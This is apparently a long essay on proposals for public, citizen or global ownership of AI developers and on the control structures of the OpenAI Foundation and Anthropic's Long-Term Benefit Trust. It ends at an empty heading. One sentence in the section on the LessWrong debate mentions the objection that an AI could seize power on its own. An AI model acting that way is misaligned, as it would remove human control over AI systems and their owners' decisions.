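OpenAI is in no position to fund even the six dollars through dividends. In the third quarter of 2026, it had about $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Selling shares to make the payments would shrink the stake year by year, as it would under the Sanders bill. The fund could instead pay nothing for a decade and hope that the shares rise. That is probably the better investment, but it would do little to help someone who has just lost a job.

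### Shares in people's own accounts

Altman had proposed something much larger in 2021. His American Equity Fund would tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept every share it received, it would own a fraction 1 − 0.975ⁿ of each company after n years, which is 22% after ten years and more than half after 28.

Proposals differ on what citizens would receive. *Moore's Law for Everything*, the essay in which Altman set out the idea, proposes sending every adult both dollars and shares each year. Gardels's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around* describes regular payments to people whose income falls below a certain level. The difference matters a great deal for control. People who receive ordinary shares also receive the votes, and can sell both immediately. If they receive only cash, the fund keeps the shares,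 and within three decades whoever runs it has most of the votes at every large company in the country.

Altman has more recently said that he would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". He has also suggested shared ownership of computing power, in which each person would get a slice of an AI system's capacity and could use it, sell it or give it away. This would give people a more direct claim on the hardware, which may be where the income ends up. But a slice of capacity carries no votes, and the company running the machines would still decide what people could do with them. If the slice were a fixed number of computing hours, it would also shrink as a share of the total with every new data center.

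Anthropic has suggested national funds with stakes in AI, as well as capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Someone would have to decide which jobs qualify, and occupations with lobbyists would argue that theirs do.

Gardels also reports a plan from a brainstorming session with Silicon Valley executives. Every listed company above a certain size would give 2% of its value in shares each year to a sovereign wealth fund. Each adult who votes would receive an account that tracks the stock market, and could not withdraw from it for at least 20 years.

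The account would be a "synthetic security", whose value tracks the shares without the citizen owning any. The fund would keep the voting rights. After 20 years, when people could first take money out, the fund would own about a third of every large listed company. Gardels argues that universal basic capital is individualist because the state only collects the shares and passes them on to private accounts. That describes another of his ideas, a 1% yearly levy on big technology companies to pay for children's accounts, but not the 20-year plan, in which the state's fund would keep the shares and citizens would have a claim on the fund.

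The 20-year wait prevents the quick sales that would soon return the shares to the rich. But it also stops people who think the fund is misusing its votes from taking their money elsewhere, and an 80-year-old would get very little out of an account. The voting requirement is riskier. It might raise turnout, but the officials who keep the voter rolls would also decide who gets paid, so a person struck from the rolls could lose both their account and their vote. A party that already wants to keep certain people from voting would have another reason to do so.

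The plan would not cover OpenAI until the company lists its shares. That may happen soon. In June, both OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*.

### Trump Accounts

Axios reports that the talks between OpenAI and the government could also lead to shares going into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children that the government launched in July 2026. CNBC's *If Elon Musk gifts SpaceX stock through Trump Accounts* reports that about 70 million accounts exist, more than 60 million of which the Treasury opened automatically. The government puts $1,000 into the accounts of citizens born from 2025 to 2028 whose parents ask for it. Children can't take the money out until they turn 18.

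Ordinary contributions go into funds that follow a broad index of American companies, such as the S&P 500. The IRS's proposed rules exclude any index of a single industry, so a parent couldn't choose an AI fund. The fund managers normally vote the shares. A child with such an account already owns a little of the listed AI industry, but has no more control over it than any other small investor in an index fund.

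Since September, temporary rules have also let the accounts hold shares of a single company if a donor gives them. Lake (2026) explains in *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts* that wealthy people can now give shares in their own companies this way if the gift goes through a charity, and can avoid the capital gains tax they might owe if they sold the shares first. Brad Gerstner, an investor who helped design the accounts, wants every child to own shares in Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*. OpenAI's shares do not qualify for now, because the US Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* limits the gifts to "readily tradable public company stock".

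SpaceX will be the first big trial. In late November it promised one new class A share to every active Trump Account, and Mint's *SpaceX to donate one share each to active Trump Accounts* reports that Elon Musk will match the gift from his own holding. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, had already pledged about 2 million shares worth $300 million, which implies a price of around $150. At that price, each child's two shares would be worth about $300, compared with $125 per American from OpenAI's offer. The company's shares should arrive in December 2026 and Musk's after June 2027, when he becomes free to sell or transfer his shares.

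The gift comes with conditions that favor the donor. *Musk's SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts' stock rules to the test* (Almazora, 2026) also reports that parents can neither refuse the shares nor sell them. The ban on sales lasts five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. The ban has exceptions, for instance if the stock exchange delists the company, but not if the company gets into financial or legal trouble. If a trustee sells too early, the trustee must buy back the same number of shares, and the child bears any loss from a higher price. Carolyn Schenck, a former IRS lawyer, told CNBC that under these rules the donor is "dictating the terms of the gift", whereas in ordinary charity the recipient or trustee has the final say.

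A ban on quick sales makes sense if the aim is lasting ownership, but a trustee who reads that the company's accounts are false should be able to sell. Under the present rules, other investors could sell at once, while up to 70 million children would have to keep their shares. The ban also helps support the share price, which benefits a donor who still owns most of his shares.

The donor also has some say over who benefits, because a contribution needs an agreement that sets out which children qualify and on what date. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* notes that SpaceX has not defined "currently active". If the term covers only accounts that a parent has claimed, the gift will miss children whose parents never filled in the form, who are probably the poorest.

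Young children can't vote their shares, so someone else must. If the votes go to parents, most won't bother to cast one or two votes at a company with so many shares. If the trustee casts them, a single institution could vote tens of millions of shares at once. Musk would have little to fear from the parents, and a trustee that wants to keep running the accounts has little reason to annoy a large donor. Before the shares arrive, the rules should specify who votes them. They could require the trustee to leave shares unvoted unless it receives instructions.

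### A regulator that owns shares

When news of the 5% offer came out, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A stake would give the government a financial interest in approving the release. This conflict of interest is the main objection to public ownership of AI companies, and it applies even more to the Sanders bill than to OpenAI's offer.

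In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that a government that owns AI shares gains from weaker regulation, less competition and faster adoption, whether or not the technology suits the purpose. If Nvidia's value doubles from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, so does the value of the fund's stake, and the fund's managers will support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy, and to American public pension funds, where the duty to earn a return overrides other goals.

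They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect to get back more than they give. Existing owners who give away 5% of the company roughly break even if its value rises by 5.3% (1/0.95 − 1). OpenAI's valuation rose by about 47% in the seven months or so after March, which is more than 5% a month. If the government's goodwill brought forward one month of that growth, the owners would have broken even. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a political move to win the administration's favor.

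The government's own incentive to oppose strict regulation is much weaker when the public's stake is only 5%. Suppose a safety rule would reduce OpenAI's value by 10%, or $85 billion. The public would lose about $4.3 billion, or $12.50 per person, which would be a strange reason to accept a serious danger. If the government owned half of the industry, a 10% fall in the industry's value would cost the public $700 billion, or about $2,060 per person, and people living on the payouts would notice. The conflict therefore grows as the fund becomes more useful. A stake large enough to replace lost wages would give voters themselves a reason to oppose strict regulation, and no rule about who sits on the fund's board can remove that reason.

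Spreading the investments helps to some extent. A fund that also owned hospitals, shops and factories would gain when AI is cheap and reliable, and lose when it causes an accident. This is a good reason to prefer the broad portfolio in OpenAI's paper to the narrow 5% stake in the talks.

Government ownership could also distort competition between AI companies. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee, but that with "a personal stake in the teams" it might help the companies it owns and hurt their rivals. Altman's condition that every leading developer give the same percentage of its shares would remove most of the reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic. It would not protect a new company that had given no shares, or developers who release their models free of charge.

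Sanders and Schneier would rather pursue the two aims separately. To share the money, they would use taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy that data centers use, or a tax on tokens, the units of text that a model processes. To influence the technology, they want public institutions to build and run their own AI models, a "public option" that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, which researchers at Swiss universities trained on public supercomputers. They admit that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest commercial models in performance, and until it does, it won't put much pressure on private companies.

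Taxes don't remove the conflict either. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits, so once OpenAI is profitable, the state will gain more from its success through the tax than through a 5% stake. A tax on energy or tokens gives the state an interest in more data centers and more AI use. Norway's oil income also comes partly from taxes, which makes it weak evidence against shares in particular. Under a US licensing rule of January 2026, sellers must give the government part of the proceeds from some AI chip sales to China, a share Mint puts at around 15 to 20%. The government thus earns money, without owning stock, from sales it restricts for national security.

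A tax on profits collects money from thousands of companies as they earn it, whereas the value of a public stake in a few AI developers changes with news about them. An official who delays a model may see the public's holding lose value the same afternoon. But a shareholder with votes can do things that a tax collector can't, such as replacing directors who hide a safety problem. The government can only do this if it keeps its votes, and many people who worry about capture want it to give them up.

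### The Intel stake

The government's largest recent share purchase gives some idea of how these conflicts work in practice. In August 2025, President Trump called for Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, to resign over past ties to China. Days later, Trump announced that the government would take about 10% of the company. Trump said that he had proposed the stake to Tan and that Tan had agreed. The government paid $8.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes chip manufacturing.

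Intel announced that the government's holding would be passive, with no seat on the board, and that the government would vote with the board on most matters. That commitment adds a tenth of the votes to management's side in disputes with other shareholders. At U.S. Steel, by contrast, the government holds a golden share that lets it veto some decisions.

The purchase has gone very well financially, though chip stocks in general rose over the same period. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that the stake peaked at $61 billion and was worth about $41 billion after a sharp fall. The lower figure is roughly $120 per American, almost the same as OpenAI's offer at the March valuation, but no citizen has an account or a claim to any of the stake.

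There is no clear evidence that regulators have since gone easy on Intel. But Intel is a weak test, because the government doesn't decide whether each new Intel chip is safe enough to release, whereas it has made that decision for OpenAI's models. The case does show the government putting pressure on a company. A president attacked Intel's chief executive, the company handed over a 10% stake, and the attacks no longer threatened his job. A company that donates shares while it waits for permission to sell its product is in a similar position, even if the donation is its own idea.

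The government can also interfere without owning shares. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in getting Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive of Nvidia in November, when the government owned no stake in the company. Trump personally held tens of millions of dollars' worth of its shares. His spokesman says that outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. A ban on public stakes would not have addressed this, but a rule against officials owning shares in the companies they oversee, like the Sanders bill's rule for commissioners, would have.

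By Mint's count, the administration has announced 43 deals for shares or rights to buy them, and analysts consider the legal basis for many of them untested. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complains that there are "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". OpenAI's shares would join this portfolio unless Congress first creates a fund with its own managers and rules.

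## Bostrom's plan for an AGI company open to investors worldwide

A stake that a government acquires through a tax or as a gift benefits the citizens of one country. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people, funds and governments anywhere in the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI, though nobody would receive shares for free. The companies would operate under the law of a host country, probably the United States, which would regulate them but promise not to take them over.

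Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and is not strongly convinced it is right. He wants people to compare it with proposed state-led projects, such as a national program like the Manhattan Project, a shared laboratory like CERN, or a treaty organization like Intelsat, through which governments built a satellite network. The status quo has since moved closer to his model. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the sale gives some idea of who would own such a company.

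### An American example

In Bostrom's most detailed version, a single "AGI Corp" would be based in the United States and traded on a stock exchange. It could be an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Its charter would require closer oversight than usual, such as more frequent board meetings. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of it.

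The company could have three classes of shares with the same right to profits. A class A share would carry one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while classes B and C might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other "key parties" could receive class C. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes as well as profits should ideally be spread widely.

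In this illustration, if everyone else held class A, the owners of class C would need only 0.1% of the shares for a majority of the votes. They would receive $1 of every $1,000 in dividends, while the family at the top of the three-company pyramid received 13% of the income. If the class C owners made the company overpay their own supplier by $100 million, their share of the loss would be $100,000.

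Bostrom wants the first public sale of shares to distribute ownership widely, but he doesn't explain how. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rival powers, could buy shares up to a high limit, perhaps 20% for any one country. A country that bought class C shares could dominate the company while staying far below this limit, so the limit should apply to votes rather than shares.

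The host government could help AGI Corp by subsidizing it, obstructing its competitors and letting it buy them up without antitrust challenges. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than having several, which is closer to the present situation. A single company might find it easier to slow down for safety, but anyone who captured it would gain much more than by capturing one of several. It would also have a strong incentive to please the government to which it owed its monopoly.

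### What the host gives up

The host country would keep its power to regulate the company. It could ban unsafe products, vet technical staff, or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. The host would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom would like to see these promises in laws and treaties, with leaders reaffirming them from time to time.

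A government that kept these promises could hardly pass the Sanders bill, because its 50% tax on AI companies' shares is the kind of measure investors would want ruled out. The protections therefore make it harder to give a stake to people who can't afford one, unless the existing owners agree.

Bostrom also wants physical obstacles to a seizure. Some data centers would be abroad, where other governments could take them if the United States broke its word. A group of countries could also hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signed messages to the American data centers, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the machines down. An American president seems unlikely to agree to this, especially if the military depends on the same machines.

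In the August 2025 version of the paper, Bostrom argues that foreign owners would be safer under ordinary American property law than under a treaty. Britain had a written agreement to continue its nuclear cooperation with the United States after the Second World War, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. A later statute can override a treaty in American courts, but not the constitutional right to fair compensation for seized property, which foreign shareholders can also sue to enforce.

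Courts can also restrain some milder forms of pressure. In August 2026 a federal court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The protection is weakest for the investors Bostrom most wants to reassure. He acknowledges that emergency laws have let the US government freeze or seize foreigners' assets during security crises, which is when a Chinese shareholder would need protection. He also cites the Black Hills, which the United States seized from the Sioux in the 1870s. The Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in 1980, but they have refused the money because they want the land. Similarly, a foreign fund that lost its AGI shares might be compensated years later but still lose the say it wanted in how the company used its technology.

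### The case against a state project

Bostrom expects AI companies and their investors to accept his model more readily than nationalization. Governments wouldn't have to fund the company, and it could start without a treaty. An international laboratory with staff from nearly 200 countries would also struggle to keep its secrets. Intelsat is the closest precedent for his model, because its member countries held shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use. He would add private investors, partly because wealthy and powerful people who own shares have a personal reason to oppose seizure of the company.

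A senator with a fortune in AGI Corp will resist nationalization, but will probably also resist an expensive safety rule. Bostrom's plan would therefore need a rule, like the one for commissioners in the Sanders bill, to keep officials from owning shares in the company they regulate.

Bostrom bases his claim about fairness on a comparison of Gini coefficients. If a fraction p of the world's people own something in equal parts and everyone else owns none of it, the Gini coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so ownership of a project that belonged equally to all of them would have a global Gini of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the Gini of global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, so ownership under his model would be less unequal than under the American project.

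That estimate looks too low. Trammell puts the Gini for publicly traded shares within America at well over 0.9, and most people in poor countries own no shares at all. If a fraction q of the world's people own shares and the Gini among those owners is g, the Gini for everyone is 1 − q(1 − g). For example, if a fifth of the world owns shares and the Gini among them is 0.8, the global Gini is 0.96, the same as for the American project. Bostrom has a stronger case when he says that his model would spread ownership over more countries and that many governments would tax the profits. He also doubts that Americans would really share a nationalized project equally.

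Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and that China might well continue its own projects even if it owned shares. He also acknowledges that the United States might restrict sales of the best AI, so that foreign owners would receive dividends but couldn't use the technology, and that most of the tax on the company's profits would go to the United States. He intends the model only for the period before superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes.

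### Who would hold the shares and the votes

Bostrom suggests that governments, sovereign wealth funds, religious organizations or charities could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to buy their own, and decide how to vote through "internal democratic processes". He doesn't say what those processes would be, who would appoint the managers or whether the dividends would reach the people the shares were bought for. The countries with the most poor people are the least likely to have a fund with billions to invest.

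Large intermediaries were buying into AI companies well before any of those companies offered shares to the public. Anthropic (2025) listed Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, and funds affiliated with the asset manager BlackRock among the significant investors in its September 2025 funding round. Bostrom notes that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in large American companies, and he compares these managers to elected representatives.

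Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its public offering, including 147 million that the banks had an option to buy. Up to a fifth of the offering had been meant for individual investors, according to Revell (2026) in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. They received 15%, and about half of the institutions that applied got nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Excluding the shares under the banks' option, 15% of the offering was about 147 million shares. The company has roughly 13 billion shares, so individuals got about 1% of it in the largest public offering in history.

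Amazon and Google together own 28.4% of Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Their class N shares carry no general voting rights, so the stakes are passive. But NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that class N shares generally become voting class A shares when the owner transfers them to an unaffiliated party. If Amazon sold its whole stake, the new votes would dilute those of the other class A holders but would not affect the founders' majority.

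That majority comes from a single class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to income. A company owned by the seven founders holds the share. Each founder has one vote in that company, so any four of them can decide how to use the 50.1%, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders' class A shares give each another 1.6% of the votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they have about 61% of the votes, although The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts their share of the company at only about 10%. The main check on them is a separate trust that elects most of the board.

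A foreign government that bought a fifth of Anthropic's class A shares would have about 10% of the votes on general matters, and the founders could outvote it even if every other outside shareholder sided with it. Bostrom hopes that rival states will accept shares as a peaceful way to gain some influence over AGI, but shares in a company with this voting structure would mostly give them a claim to dividends.

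### The debate on LessWrong

Bostrom also published the paper on the online forum LessWrong, where it drew a long discussion. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, summarizes the objections and Bostrom's replies. Wei Dai, a programmer and longtime contributor to the forum, objected that the plan rewards the founders and early investors of AI companies, who in his view have increased the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answered that society doesn't generally fine people for increasing this risk, and that it would be wrong to confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules. He thought moral praise and blame were better tools. He also said his model would allow higher taxes if they stayed well below 100%, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion.

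Dai's argument is the stronger one here. A tax that starts at $1 trillion would not affect Anthropic's founders, who are worth over $20 billion each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which answers part of the complaint about money. But the pledge need not reduce their power, because the class F share carries votes whether or not its owners are rich. Financial Express also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts and receive the income from those shares.

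Another critic argued that insiders can profit in ways other shareholders never see, for example by building a superintelligence that favors the insiders. Bostrom replied that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too, so critics would have to show that companies are worse. He added that under his model either the company or the host government could veto a dangerous project, whereas only the government could veto a state project.

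Bostrom is right that a minister may have as little personal stake in a public fund's income as a founder with class C shares has in AGI Corp's profits. But the two vetoes help only when the company and the government disagree. If a president wants an AI loyal to him and the founders want permission to release it, they can make a deal, and neither veto will protect the other shareholders.

One commenter doubted that foreigners could trust any American promise under President Trump. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still lend to the US government for 30 years at interest rates that are not especially high by historical standards. This shows that they expect to be repaid, but not that they expect to keep their votes in a company the government considers vital to national security. The United States can already restrict the voting rights of foreign investors in defense firms.

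Others objected that the plan does nothing to stop an AI from seizing power on its own. Bostrom agreed that it doesn't particularly address this, but said the alternatives share the problem. He also accepted that anyone who wants to halt AGI altogether needs a different plan.

### Which forms of capture the protections address

Bostrom's protections mostly guard against the host state taking the company or its assets. They are stronger against this than anything in the Sanders bill, because changing the Constitution is much harder than amending a statute. They also make it harder for the host to change the rules against investors, though it could still impose a rule that stops short of seizure, such as a freeze on foreigners' votes.

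The plan's safeguards do little about how votes are used. The limit on each country's holding would help if it applied to votes, but the share classes make it cheaper for a small group to control the company. The plan relies on a more active board and the ordinary law of listed companies to guard against tunnelling and high pay for insiders. That law offers some protection, since listed companies must publish accounts and shareholders can sue, but it was not written for owners with a thousand votes a share.

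None of the protections apply within the funds that would buy shares for the poor. If a poor country's government bought 1% of AGI Corp for its citizens, American courts would defend the fund's title to the shares against the US government. They would normally do so even if the family of the poor country's president ran the fund and kept the dividends, because the fund, not the citizens, would be the shareholder. Bostrom already suggests selling the stronger shares only to citizens of countries that accept certain rules on AI. The company could likewise sell those shares only to funds that publish their accounts and votes and pay dividends directly to citizens.

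## The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a small body that is meant to control the company for the benefit of humanity. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints OpenAI's directors and owns about a quarter of its shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, elects most of the company's board and has no claim on its profits. Both bodies are intermediaries for about eight billion beneficiaries, who cannot vote on who runs them or collect a dividend.

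### From capped profits to 26% of the shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit to raise money, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped claims with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion when the deal closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft got 27% (Fortune, 2025). *Built to benefit everyone*, by the chair of OpenAI's board (Taylor, 2025), adds that the Foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone.

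Suppose the investors' caps total C and the company eventually pays out V. Under the old terms, treated as a simple cap, the charity gets V − C, or nothing if V is below C. Under the new terms, with 26% of the shares, it gets 0.26V. The charity gets the same amount either way when V = C/0.74, or about 1.35 times the caps. If the caps totaled $1 trillion and the company paid out $500 billion, the charity would get nothing under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the charity would get $9 trillion under the old terms and $2.6 trillion under the new ones.

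The charity's old claim was therefore worth little if OpenAI did merely well, and a vast amount if AI took over most of the economy, which is the case that matters most for broad ownership. In the restructuring, the charity gave up much of its income in that case for more certain income in the others. The extra shares at the milestone would restore part of that lost income.

At the $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI's latest funding round, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, or about $40 for each person in the world. A 5% annual payout would come to $2 per person. Individuals will not receive this payment, because the Foundation's directors decide which causes count as benefiting humanity.

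### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares called Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's non-voting Class N), not from its 26% stake. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as it holds these shares. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell itself or create most other kinds of shares that can vote for directors. New funding rounds, a stock market listing or the proposed gift of shares to the public would dilute the Foundation's income right but not its control.

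Under the memorandum, the Foundation has "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so other shareholders could also have a right to remove them. This probably matters little, since the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The larger weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. At closing, every Foundation director also sat on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance". But a director who thinks the Group's board is failing would have to persuade fellow Foundation directors to dismiss themselves from it.

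The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a partial remedy. Within a year of the deal, by late October 2026, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including Kolter, who don't serve on the Group's board. If the Foundation has eight directors, the other six could still sit on both boards and outvote those two.

OpenAI's nonprofit board once used its power against management, in November 2023, before the restructuring, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all of the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it also needed the employees to stay, because an AI developer without its staff is not worth much to humanity or anyone else.

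### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI had planned to end the charity's oversight of the company. It dropped that plan in 2025 after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both then spent months reviewing the revised plan and agreed not to object to it in return for commitments from OpenAI.

Most importantly, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The safety committee stays with the Foundation and can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. As the committee's chair, Kolter receives all the information that the Group's directors regularly get.

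This is a stronger rule than the five unranked goals in the Sanders bill, because it establishes which goal takes priority. But it applies only to safety and security, which the California memorandum does not define. On everything else, such as prices or who gets access to the best models, directors may weigh the mission against profit.

The rule also leaves the directors a way to consider the Foundation's own finances. If stopping a release cut OpenAI's latest valuation by 10%, the Foundation's 26% stake would lose $32.5 billion in value. The directors are not allowed to count this as a loss to a shareholder, but they could argue that having $32.5 billion less for charity is a loss to the mission.

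The attorneys general can't veto much directly. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. Within that time California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and it can sue if it objects. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares, so the main protection against the Foundation changing the rules depends on California's attorney general being able to review the proposal within the notice period and being willing to sue.

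In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for the OpenAI Foundation means "all of humanity", but she is elected by the voters of a state with about a million people. California's memorandum shows how local interests can influence this kind of oversight. Its first commitment is to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, it emphasizes jobs and tax revenue, and it requires the same 21 days' notice for moving the headquarters as for abandoning the mission. People in Lagos or Jakarta are equally beneficiaries, but they gain nothing from the headquarters staying in San Francisco.

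### Did the charity lose value or control?

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the plan, counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the coalition's letters, called the mission-only rule for safety decisions one of two "silver linings", according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

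Others doubt that the Foundation's control is real. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the two boards as virtually identical and the Foundation's directors as largely deferential to Altman. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the news site CalMatters asked OpenAI what would preserve the Foundation's independence and got no response.

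On value, OpenAI replies that the Foundation now has resources before AGI arrives. This is a fair point, because under the caps the Foundation might have waited decades for its first dollar. On legality, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that it was complying fully with the law and that many of the critics' arguments rested on factual errors. Some of those arguments were also before the courts at the time, in a case Elon Musk had brought.

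Musk co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor, so he had a basis for claiming that the change had wronged him personally. Ordinary members of the public have no such basis, although the charity exists for them too. A court considered humanity's interest because Musk, who was very rich and owned a competitor, had his own reasons to sue.

I think the charity probably got a reasonable price for a claim that nobody knew how to value, but a bad one if the most ambitious forecasts about AI come true. It kept as much formal control as it had before, though after November 2023 that may not have been much.

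### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic created its trust by contract. It was never a charity, so it had no conversion for an attorney general to approve. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust holds a single Class T share, which has no right to income and generally no vote except to elect and remove the Class T directors, who account for a majority of the authorized board seats. NDTV Profit points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive and can only replace directors who refuse to do so.

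The trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, reports that by October 2026 the board had seven seats and the trust elected four. Common shareholders had elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred shareholders had elected one director.

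One of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. He had the deciding vote for about five months because the trustees hadn't filled the seat, even though they were entitled to choose a majority of the board.

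The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. If they decide by majority, any three of the five can re-elect one another every year and pick the other two. In October 2026 there were four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) covered Stubbs's appointment shortly before the company published its prospectus.

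The blogger Zvi says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees are distinguished and probably hard to bribe. But someone has to notice when a safety test is inadequate, and a former central banker may not be able to.

### What changed for the stock market listing

Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power until the company prepared to list its shares, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their Class F share now gives them a voting majority and lets them fill every board seat that the trust doesn't, including one that outside investors used to fill. New shares can't dilute Class F. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if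 most of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares.

The founders' majority can end. If fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F share without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board will then split into three groups of directors with three-year terms, so that an outsider who buys a majority of the shares can't replace all the shareholders' directors at once. The trust's Class T share has no end date.

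The trust is meant to safeguard humanity, but it has also removed a safeguard for shareholders, perhaps unintentionally. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some ordinary rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

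Anthropic put 5% of its shares into its Public Benefit Fund. These non-voting shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. To the extent that humanity has a right to Anthropic's income, the fund now holds it, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds humanity's control right and receives no income. At OpenAI, the Foundation holds both rights.

One clear advantage of separating control from ownership is that Anthropic's trustees lose no money if they delay a profitable model, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors would have less to give away. The disadvantage is that the trustees also lose no money if they do their job badly.

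### Who can overrule the trustees

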